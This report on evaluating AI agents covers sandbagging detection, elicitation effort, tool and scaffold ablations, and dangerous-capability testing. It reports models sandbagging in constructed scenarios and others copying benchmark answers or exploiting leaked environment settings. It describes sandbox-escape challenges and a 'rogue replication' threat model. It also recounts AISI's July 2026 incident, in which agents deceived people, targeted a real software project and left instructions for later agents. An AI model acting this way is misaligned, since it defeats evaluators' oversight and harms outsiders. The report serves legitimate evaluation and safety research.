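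Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could tell which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the second team had classified only one model correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

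Prompting misled the investigators because it often raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. Their expectations also misled them when they found one honest model's mediocre performance suspicious. That model was a copy of a small reference model, padded to look larger.

Training on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a large gain did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The gain also did not measure how much ability a model had been hiding. On a cybersecurity test, one sandbagger improved by about 35 points after training but by only 13 when given its password.

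That test is especially relevant to agents because the model underperformed partly by making tool calls that failed. An evaluator following METR's guidelines might well have classed these as spurious failures and fixed them without suspecting anything. The investigators noticed the failed calls, but an honest model made similar mistakes. The investigators ran out of time before setting up training for tasks with tools.

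The evidence about frontier models comes mainly from constructed situations. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which these models behaved differently when evaluated, imitated less capable systems, or schemed in scenarios designed to tempt them. The noise-injection paper builds on one 2024 scenario that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 to underperform. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in real evaluations. At the end of 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably still catch current models.

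Sandbagging could also arise by accident. For example, training that penalises only open refusals might teach a model to give poor answers instead. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on correct demonstrations of the test task before measuring dangerous abilities, without first trying to prove that it is sandbagging. For an agent, each demonstration would be a complete run with its tool calls, which takes more work to produce than a written answer.

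### How far published tests lag behind

Many published evaluations fall short simply because they test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used software to read the 4,766 papers whose full text was available. It measured the gap between the best model in each paper and the best one on the market at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150.

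The median paper was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, since medical researchers state dates far more often than coding researchers. There is a lag in both the full set and the dated papers, but its size is uncertain.

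Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall problem a "publication elicitation gap". The index measures only how old or weak the tested model was, not whether researchers got the model's best performance, and most papers leave out the details a reader would need to judge this. Only 5.6% of the full-text papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had any, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A reader of a paper reporting that AI fails at a task should therefore check which model the researchers tested and what tools it had.

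### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient. An evaluator can always try another prompt or a larger budget. METR's guidelines let evaluators stop once they can state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. This check is useful, but both teams may overlook the same idea.

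Another standard is to match the resources of a plausible attacker, which gives evaluators a stopping point and shows that some common tests stop far too early. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so 50 attempts would cost about $500. An individual could afford that, so a test limited to one attempt and 2.5 million tokens represents a much poorer attacker. The attacker's access also matters, because someone who has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model, and a test without fine-tuning would underestimate what they could do.

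Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, this is $200. Cost per success should fall as the budget per run grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular recommend testing near the budget where it is lowest. However, testing at that budget may not reveal everything a model can do, and an attacker with a valuable target could reasonably spend more.

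The attacker standard is still the most useful of these, because it ties the amount of effort to the harm the test is meant to rule out. But evaluators have to guess who the attackers are and what they can spend, and the answer changes as tokens get cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues point to a way to rely less on that guess, which is to publish the whole curve. Its low end shows what someone with little money could do and its high end shows what a well-funded group could do, so readers can choose the attacker that worries them.

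## Measuring what the tools and scaffold contribute

An agent's score measures the performance of the whole system, so even a well-elicited score doesn't show how much the model, the tools and the scaffold each contributed. Researchers can separate these contributions by ablation, which means removing a component and running the same tasks again. But when tools work in combination, removing them one at a time gives misleading results.

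### Two tools, four conditions

A factorial ablation runs the same tasks with every combination of the tools. Testing an agent that has code execution and a browser takes four conditions: neither tool, each tool alone, and both. The scores in this table are invented.

| Tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Code only | 20% |
| Browsing only | 15% |
| Both | 55% |

Code alone adds 10 points and browsing alone adds 5. If the tools contributed independently, the agent would score 25% with both. It scores 55%, so the other 30 points come from the combination. With *Y* for the score, this interaction is

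*Y*(both) − *Y*(code) − *Y*(browsing) + *Y*(none) = 55 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 30

The formula adds *Y*(none) back because subtracting both single-tool scores removes that baseline twice.

If the experimenter had only removed one tool at a time from the full agent, the score would have dropped by 40 points without code and by 35 without browsing. These losses total 75 points, although the two tools together add only 45.

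An interaction can also be negative, which often means that one tool can replace the other. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Claude Opus 5 normally solved 35 or 36 of 45 hard programming tasks. Removing only its file-editing tools changed the result by at most one task, as did removing only its shell. A shell can also edit files, so these small changes don't show that the agent could do without both. With neither, it probably could not change a file at all.

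The interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it includes the chance error in all four scores. If each condition in the invented example used a separate set of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 15 to 45 points. Using the same tasks in every condition usually narrows this interval.

A model that learned to work with tools may do unusually badly in a no-tool condition where the prompt forbids them, which would exaggerate the tools' contribution.

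### More than two tools

Each tool can be present or absent, so testing every combination of *n* tools takes 2^*n* conditions. That is 256 for eight tools and more than a million for 20. An experimenter could instead test only no tools, each tool alone and each pair, which takes 37 conditions for eight tools and 211 for 20. This finds every interaction between two tools but misses outcomes that require three tools at once, such as the discounted travel bundle in Spera's example.

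Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total gain among the tools. For every order in which the tools could be added, the experimenter records how much each tool raises the score when it is added, then averages each tool's gains across the orders. In the invented example, code adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. Browsing adds 5 or 35, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full 45-point gain.

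An exact calculation still needs all 2^*n* conditions, but a random sample can give an estimate. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) used about 130 runs per question instead of 256 for an agent with eight tools. That method tests a fixed share of the combinations, so at the same rate 20 tools would need more than 500,000 runs. For larger sets of tools, the share has to shrink, which makes the estimates less certain.

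AgentSHAP scores each run by how similar the response is to the one the agent gives with all its tools. Removing the highest-valued tool lowered this similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-valued one lowered it by 0.05. The method can therefore identify which tools shape a response. But a tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer would also get a high value, so a capability test should instead score runs by whether the agent succeeds.

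Shapley values also don't show interactions, as Horovicz acknowledges. Suppose the invented scores had been 10% with no tools, 35% with code, 30% with browsing and 55% with both. The Shapley values would again be 25 points for code and 20 for browsing, but the interaction would be zero. An evaluator who wants to know what a combination makes possible therefore needs to calculate the interaction directly.

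### Which tasks become solvable

An agent's average score can be the same with and without tools even if it solves different tasks. For example, an agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks in both conditions might solve the same 50 each time or a completely different 50. Solved-set analysis compares the two lists of solved tasks to find the ones the agent solves only with tools.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write Python code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one run, an agent had to identify a glove's material. Its code only loaded and displayed the original image again, and a model without tools got the answer right on the first try.

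The researchers compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and with a separate text-only model trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved in at least one of these two ways. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These overlaps somewhat favor the settings without tools, which had two chances at each problem. The tools also hurt about as often as they helped. Of the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it solved 9.3% only with tools and 9.4% only without them.

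To see which part of a tool call mattered, Guo and colleagues kept the agents' code but replaced its results with a blank. DeepEyesV2's score on a chart-reading test fell only from 88.1% to 87.1%. When they kept the results and deleted the code, the score fell to 80.2%. Writing the code may have helped the model organise its reasoning, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Thyme depended slightly more on the results.

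### Where tools did help

Tools that bring in new information can help a model much more than cropping an image, which only gives it another view of something it already has. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models nine tools, including web search, specialised vision models and a coding tool that could combine their results. The models' average scores on 22 image benchmarks were 9.7 to 12.6 points higher with the tools than without them.

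The tools helped most where they supplied something the models lacked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 28.0% to 53.7% on a benchmark that requires searching for information about images, and from 10.6 to 36.0 on one that requires locating every object of a given kind. On questions about everyday scenes, the smaller GPT-6 Luna gained only 0.1 points.

More computation doesn't explain the improvement. Without tools, Luna averaged 48.0 at its highest reasoning setting, and its tokens cost $3.17 per 1,000 questions. With the tools and a medium reasoning setting, it averaged 56.5, and its tokens cost $0.92 per 1,000 questions, excluding the cost of running the tools.

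However, much of the gain came from the scaffold around the tools. Zhou and colleagues added the components one after another to two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model and averaged the scores over four groups of tasks.

| Components | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Tools with raw output | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| Clearer tool descriptions and output | 44.2 | 48.8 |
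| Memory for text and data | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Memory for images as well | 47.1 | 52.5 |

The tools alone account for less than two fifths of the total gain. On general questions about images, adding them lowered the smaller model's score from 58.0 to 52.4, and the other components then more than made up the loss. Each component's share of the gain depends on the order in which the components were added, because some components rely on others. A memory for tool results, for example, is useless without tools.

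The effect of tools also depends on who made them. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on websites, with and without ready-made functions that can replace a series of clicks. The agents could click and type in both conditions, so the functions mainly served as shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of WebArena benchmark tasks that three of the models solved, without and with the functions. Each column uses a different scaffold.

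| Model | Functions by people | Functions by GPT-5-mini | Functions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

Functions written by people helped all five models, but functions written by a model consistently helped only models weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the stronger model passing on some of its ability.

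GPT-5 gained 13.4 points from the human-made functions, but even with them it scored lower than it did in the second scaffold with no functions. Part of the gain may therefore have come from fixing a weak set-up.

Strong models can also pass on ability through a whole scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. When Opus reasoned for longer, the scaffolds worked better and contained more of the solution, including code that solved parts of the tasks directly. An ablation would correctly credit such a gain to the scaffold, but the gain partly reflects the ability of the model that wrote the scaffold.

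Web access can also inflate a score by letting the agent look up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 programming tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Liu and Han found that, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. On such a benchmark, a browsing ablation would show a gain from web access that has little to do with programming ability.

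### METR's scaffold experiments

In 2024, METR estimated how much further work on a finished model could improve its performance, using 195 tasks in areas such as programming, research questions and system administration. With a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%.

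METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The experiment suggested that basic training for agent work mattered most and that large further gains were hard to get. The experiment may have overstated the first gain, since METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. It may also have understated what people with full access to the model could add.

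By February 2026, companies had put far more work into their own coding scaffolds, and METR checked whether its general-purpose ones were limiting models' performance. It compared Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its time horizon in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also compared GPT-5's time horizons in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates and rates several actions before choosing one.

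To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR's Triframe scaffold therefore did somewhat better than Codex, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The company scaffolds may have done worse because METR's agents worked alone, whereas the developers designed the scaffolds mainly for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to make further changes, although there was no user to reply. A model trained specifically for Codex might also have done better. A shortage of tokens does not seem to have held Claude Code back, since four times as many barely changed its result.

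### A controlled comparison on general tasks

Starace compared ReAct with two scaffolds that impose more structure, testing five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold made a complete plan before acting, and the other had separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, a difference of 28 points.

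Those figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault between the scaffold and Anthropic's service. Counting them as wrong answers halves the largest gap for Opus to 14 points. GPT-5.5 had no such faults, and its gap was 6 points. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. But among the Anthropic models, the most capable had the largest gap on the harder questions when the faulty runs were left out.

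ReAct used a full browser, while the other scaffolds used web search and had a text editor, so comparing ReAct with them mixes the effects of tools and scaffold. Reasoning was off for every model, and a scaffold that makes the model plan may help more in that case than it would with reasoning on.

### Coding agents and the cost of a scaffold

Several 2026 studies of coding agents found that the choice of scaffold affected cost more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold. This does not necessarily mean it cost 40 times as much, because scaffolds count tokens differently and providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

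Dan and colleagues report the same pattern for models with downloadable weights. However, the 11 systems in their main comparison solved 87% to 99% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much.

Liu and Han provide the strongest evidence because they also repeated runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a shell. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same system changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks across pairs of runs. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

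For four models, they also compared the scaffolds in pairs on a larger set of 447 tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. At each provider's prices, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models. For another model, it cost three to four times as much and brought no detectable improvement.

### Why other reports show large effects

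Some large differences in scores come from faulty connections between a scaffold and a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Comparing the minimally connected scaffold with a rival would mostly have measured the effect of the connection.

Chance variation between single runs can also look like an effect. In another cited study, ten runs of the same unchanged system differed by up to 6 points. With only 45 tasks, an experimenter would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. Many published comparisons are no larger than this and include no reruns to show how much the score varies by chance.

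Other effects are real but specific to one model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger task set. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response exceeded a length limit. This happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Training can also make a model depend on a scaffold, since models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs have lost as much as 29 points in another.

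Studies' different starting points explain much of the remaining disagreement. METR in 2026 and Liu and Han compared working scaffolds, all of which could edit files and run programs. A scaffold that gives a model its first way to search the web or handle a long task can add far more. This doesn't explain every large effect, such as the improvement on 169 software tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, which is larger than ordinary rerun variation would suggest.

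A scaffold's contribution can also shrink as models learn to do what it does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match scaffolded systems without the scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded systems, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. An ablation result from one model may therefore not hold for a later one.

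### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a web-browsing test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

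A tool's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the computation used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the tool, and *C′* is the computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. If the model without the tool would need five times as much training computation, the gain is 5.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Its gain on translation was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though it had a translation tool.

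Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and adding them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But a technique that adds little to the training cost can still take much more computation to run. One scaffold let GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 at programming, a gain of more than 10, but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

Many of these figures are lower bounds, because the researchers relied on published results and had few models to compare. They estimated a gain of about 400 for one scaffold on a question-answering test by drawing a line through just two data points.

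The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of training computation instead of a single number. Josephson found that some improvements to training help only at large scale (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Josephson did not cover tools or other techniques applied after training, but Davidson and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more.

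The combined gain from separate techniques need not equal the product of their individual gains. Suppose, in the earlier invented example, that every tenfold increase in training raises the score without tools by 15 points. Code alone adds 10 points, which is equivalent to about 4.6 times as much training, and browsing alone adds 5 points, which is equivalent to about 2.2 times as much. Multiplying these gains predicts that the two tools together would be equivalent to 10 times as much training. Together they actually add 45 points, which is equivalent to 1,000 times as much.

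Forecasters have to guess at such effects. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a forecast for the organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel concluded that the data were insufficient. They did not know how well different techniques combine, and they could not properly define the "average task" their forecast relied on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats an informal estimate by Anthropic that such techniques roughly triple efficiency each year, but notes that nearly all the techniques studied date from 2022 and 2023.

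The unit cannot be used when no amount of training would let the model do the task by itself. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an agent that carried out chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment. A language model of any size would be unable to do this without the equipment, so *C′* does not exist. For abilities like these, which are very important for judging risk, an evaluator has to report the success rates with and without the tools.

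## How dangerous-capability evaluations set tool access

An evaluator testing whether an agent could cause severe harm has to decide which tools to give it. Too few tools will make a dangerous agent look safe. But some tools that would make the test realistic could also harm people outside the test.

Evaluators usually use a threat model to decide which tools an agent gets. The threat model describes who might cause the harm, what resources they have and which steps they would find hardest. Evaluators then give the agent the tools such a person would have, or safe substitutes.

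### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two threat models for cybersecurity: a malicious user directing the model against well-protected systems, and the model taking harmful action that nobody authorised. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

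A test for the Critical level has to give the model extensive resources. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code and working copies of a browser and an operating system, tools for taking programs apart, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised the runs for safety but could not offer ideas, since the threshold concerns what the model can do alone. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. That copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

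OpenAI made the opposite choice about internet access for ExploitGym, the test at the centre of its July 2026 incident. The updated version keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing software during a run. This makes it harder for the agent to cheat or escape the sandbox. The test probably loses little realism, because each task already supplies the source code, a compiled target and a description of the flaw.

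The security company Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Web access may not explain the better results that OpenAI's experts obtained, because their targets were different and the subagents and long runs may also have helped. Only testing the same targets with and without web access could separate these effects.

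AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its hardest is a company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. It also says that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Leaving out defenders raises a score, while withholding a tool tends to lower it, so a single test can contain errors in both directions.

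In another of the institute's cyber tests, in July 2026, agents had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test was meant to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous use, were off for the same reason.

### Biology

Models get fewer tools in biology tests. At OpenAI's "High" level, the threat is a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI hypothesizes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. Its four tests for this level therefore consist of questions about laboratory work, mostly about procedures that have gone wrong. The model answers in writing, without access to a laboratory.

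In these tests, safeguards can affect scores more than tools do. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong and refused 16. Its score of 63% was below the expert baseline of 80%, but counting refusals as successes raised it to 90%. Excluding the refused questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction puts the model above the experts. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a conservative upper bound, which is reasonable because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

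At the Critical level, the threat is an expert developing a new kind of biological weapon, or a model completing the whole engineering process without human help. The tests for this level do include tools. In one, the model has a Python environment, web search and measurements for 5,000 variants of a viral shell, and it predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. OpenAI treats this as a stand-in for more dangerous design work. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the real measurements, below the provisional threshold of 0.600. Another test provides specialised biological models as tools, and Astra also scored below that test's threshold.

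In all four current Critical tests, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done. This is safe and easy to score, but it leaves out laboratory work, even though OpenAI's own threat modelling lists laboratory automation among the main bottlenecks. A prediction test cannot show what an agent could do if it could use automated equipment and learn from its failed experiments.

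A closed environment can also contain tools that nobody meant to grant. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to choose among five candidate proteins without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one was correct from an environment setting whose name included "single_true".

Testing a model with one layer of safeguards removed shows how well the next layer works. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions with all their biological safeguards, with only the external classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have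 hidden the weakness. SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological abilities.

### Autonomous operation

METR's threat model for autonomous operation is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run, and avoid shutdown. A fully realistic test would give an agent money and accounts with cloud providers, then have fraud investigators try to stop it. METR instead measures how well agents do on software tasks and judges whether that level of skill would be enough for rogue replication.

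METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes at a 50% success rate. Its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication, partly because earlier agents had done worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. This conclusion covered only six months of progress at the usual rate, and that period has ended.

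OpenAI's newer Sandbox Bench tests a narrower ability, getting past a sandbox. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and filter network traffic. The agent gets the source code and an isolated copy to attack. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components because further barriers surround them. But the result affects every evaluation that uses a sandbox to separate the agent from the outside world.

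### AI research

The threat in AI research is that models could speed up the development of more capable models. METR sets its threshold at AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster. Evaluators can give agents realistic tools with little danger to outsiders, because the work consists of writing code and training small models. The main resource they withhold is computing power.

In PostTrainBench Lite, for example, an agent has five hours to improve a small model's score on a benchmark, with one H100 processor (a chip used to train AI models), internet access and a store of datasets. Internet access makes the task more like real research, but it also lets the agent find the test questions and train the small model on them. Another model therefore checks for cheating and gives a score of zero to any run where it finds some.

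OpenAI also gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level that would indicate High capability. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI concedes that this test doesn't show whether Astra could design and run training at the largest scale. Nobody is likely to give an agent thousands of processors for a test, so claims about large-scale research have to be extrapolated from small experiments.

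### What the reports record

The table shows the access granted in some of these tests. "Not stated" means the test's description doesn't give the detail, although it may appear elsewhere in the same document.

| Test | Tools | Internet | Safeguards off | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and operating system (OpenAI) | Source code, analysis tools, up to 64 subagents | Web access | Not stated | Not stated |
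| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | Source code, compiled target | None | Not stated | Capped, figure not stated |
| Irregular's cyber tests (OpenAI) | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cyber ranges, July 2026 (AISI) | Virtual machine, software the agent downloads | Open | Cyber classifiers | Not stated |
| Viral shells (OpenAI) | Python, experimental data | Web search | Not stated | Not stated |
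| Software tasks (METR) | METR's own scaffold | Not stated | Not stated | 32 million per attempt |
| PostTrainBench Lite (OpenAI) | One H100, datasets | Yes | Not stated | Not stated (five-hour limit) |

The token budget is the detail most often missing from evaluation reports. Reporting hours only partly makes up for this, because 64 subagents can use far more tokens in an hour than one agent can.

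A model's name may not reveal which safeguards were on. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. A low score for Fable 5 in those areas might show only that the safeguards work.

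Some assessments also rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Such a comparison is useful only if both models had equivalent tools and similar elicitation.

Not all developers divide the risks the same way. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Manipulation is particularly hard to test realistically because the most important thing to give the model is access to a person it can try to manipulate.

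### What frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rules on tools. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models who choose to sign the code. Signatories agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, for example by fine-tuning the model or adjusting its scaffold, tools and computation. The elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could manage and how people are expected to use the model, including by providing tools equivalent to those they would have.

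Those two standards can require different tests. A company might sell a model without a browser, but an attacker who stole the model could add one. A test can also match the product's list of tools and still fall short of the code's purpose. An office assistant tested in an empty workspace has the same calendar tool as the deployed one, but it has no colleagues' calendars to read and nobody to receive its invitations.

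Developers' own frameworks have relied more on the attacker standard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests that approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's October 2024 policy directed evaluators to account for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Google's February 2025 framework described adding scaffolding and other aids so that tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build. Developers revise these documents often, so these versions may not reflect their current commitments.

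The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. This earlier trigger leaves more margin for error, but a test that gives the model too few tools could still fail to detect that it has reached a tracked level.

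OpenAI doesn't give the model every tool that might raise its score in every test. For example, it kept ExploitGym offline. In its system card, OpenAI says it tried various scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" and describes the results as lower bounds on what the model can do. That description is fair, but it leaves readers to judge how far the model's true abilities might exceed those bounds.

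### What an outside evaluator takes on trust

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists the assumptions behind its conclusions and, beside each one, the information OpenAI gave METR to support it. METR states that it did not independently verify OpenAI's assertions and assumed they were true.

In its assertions about elicitation, OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. OpenAI further said that it did not rely on the model internally for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not access or perform the company's security-critical functions without some human oversight.

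METR could check part of this itself. It raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest ever, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse than its own. METR then reviewed failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, some of which assumed affordances the agent lacked. Excluding the seven tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

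But an outsider cannot search a company for tools that nobody has mentioned. Without the training records, it also cannot confirm how the developer trained the model. The promise about elicitation also depends on the words "known" and "drastically". Suppose a company has two internal tools that each help slightly but together help a great deal. If staff have only tried them separately, the company could leave out both and still be telling the truth.

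Publication was not fully independent either. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Disclosing these constraints lets readers take them into account but doesn't show whether the review changed anything.

Short testing periods also limit evaluations. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report a week later. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was short. An evaluator with so little time may have to accept the developer's account of which tools and settings work best.

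### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July, AISI ran a test comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models for a total of 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, but they could reach the open internet.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines involved. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Agents had tried to interfere with a public software project, deceive people and influence other AI systems. A person stopped the most serious attempt, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

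Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These rates are weak evidence about how the models compare, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

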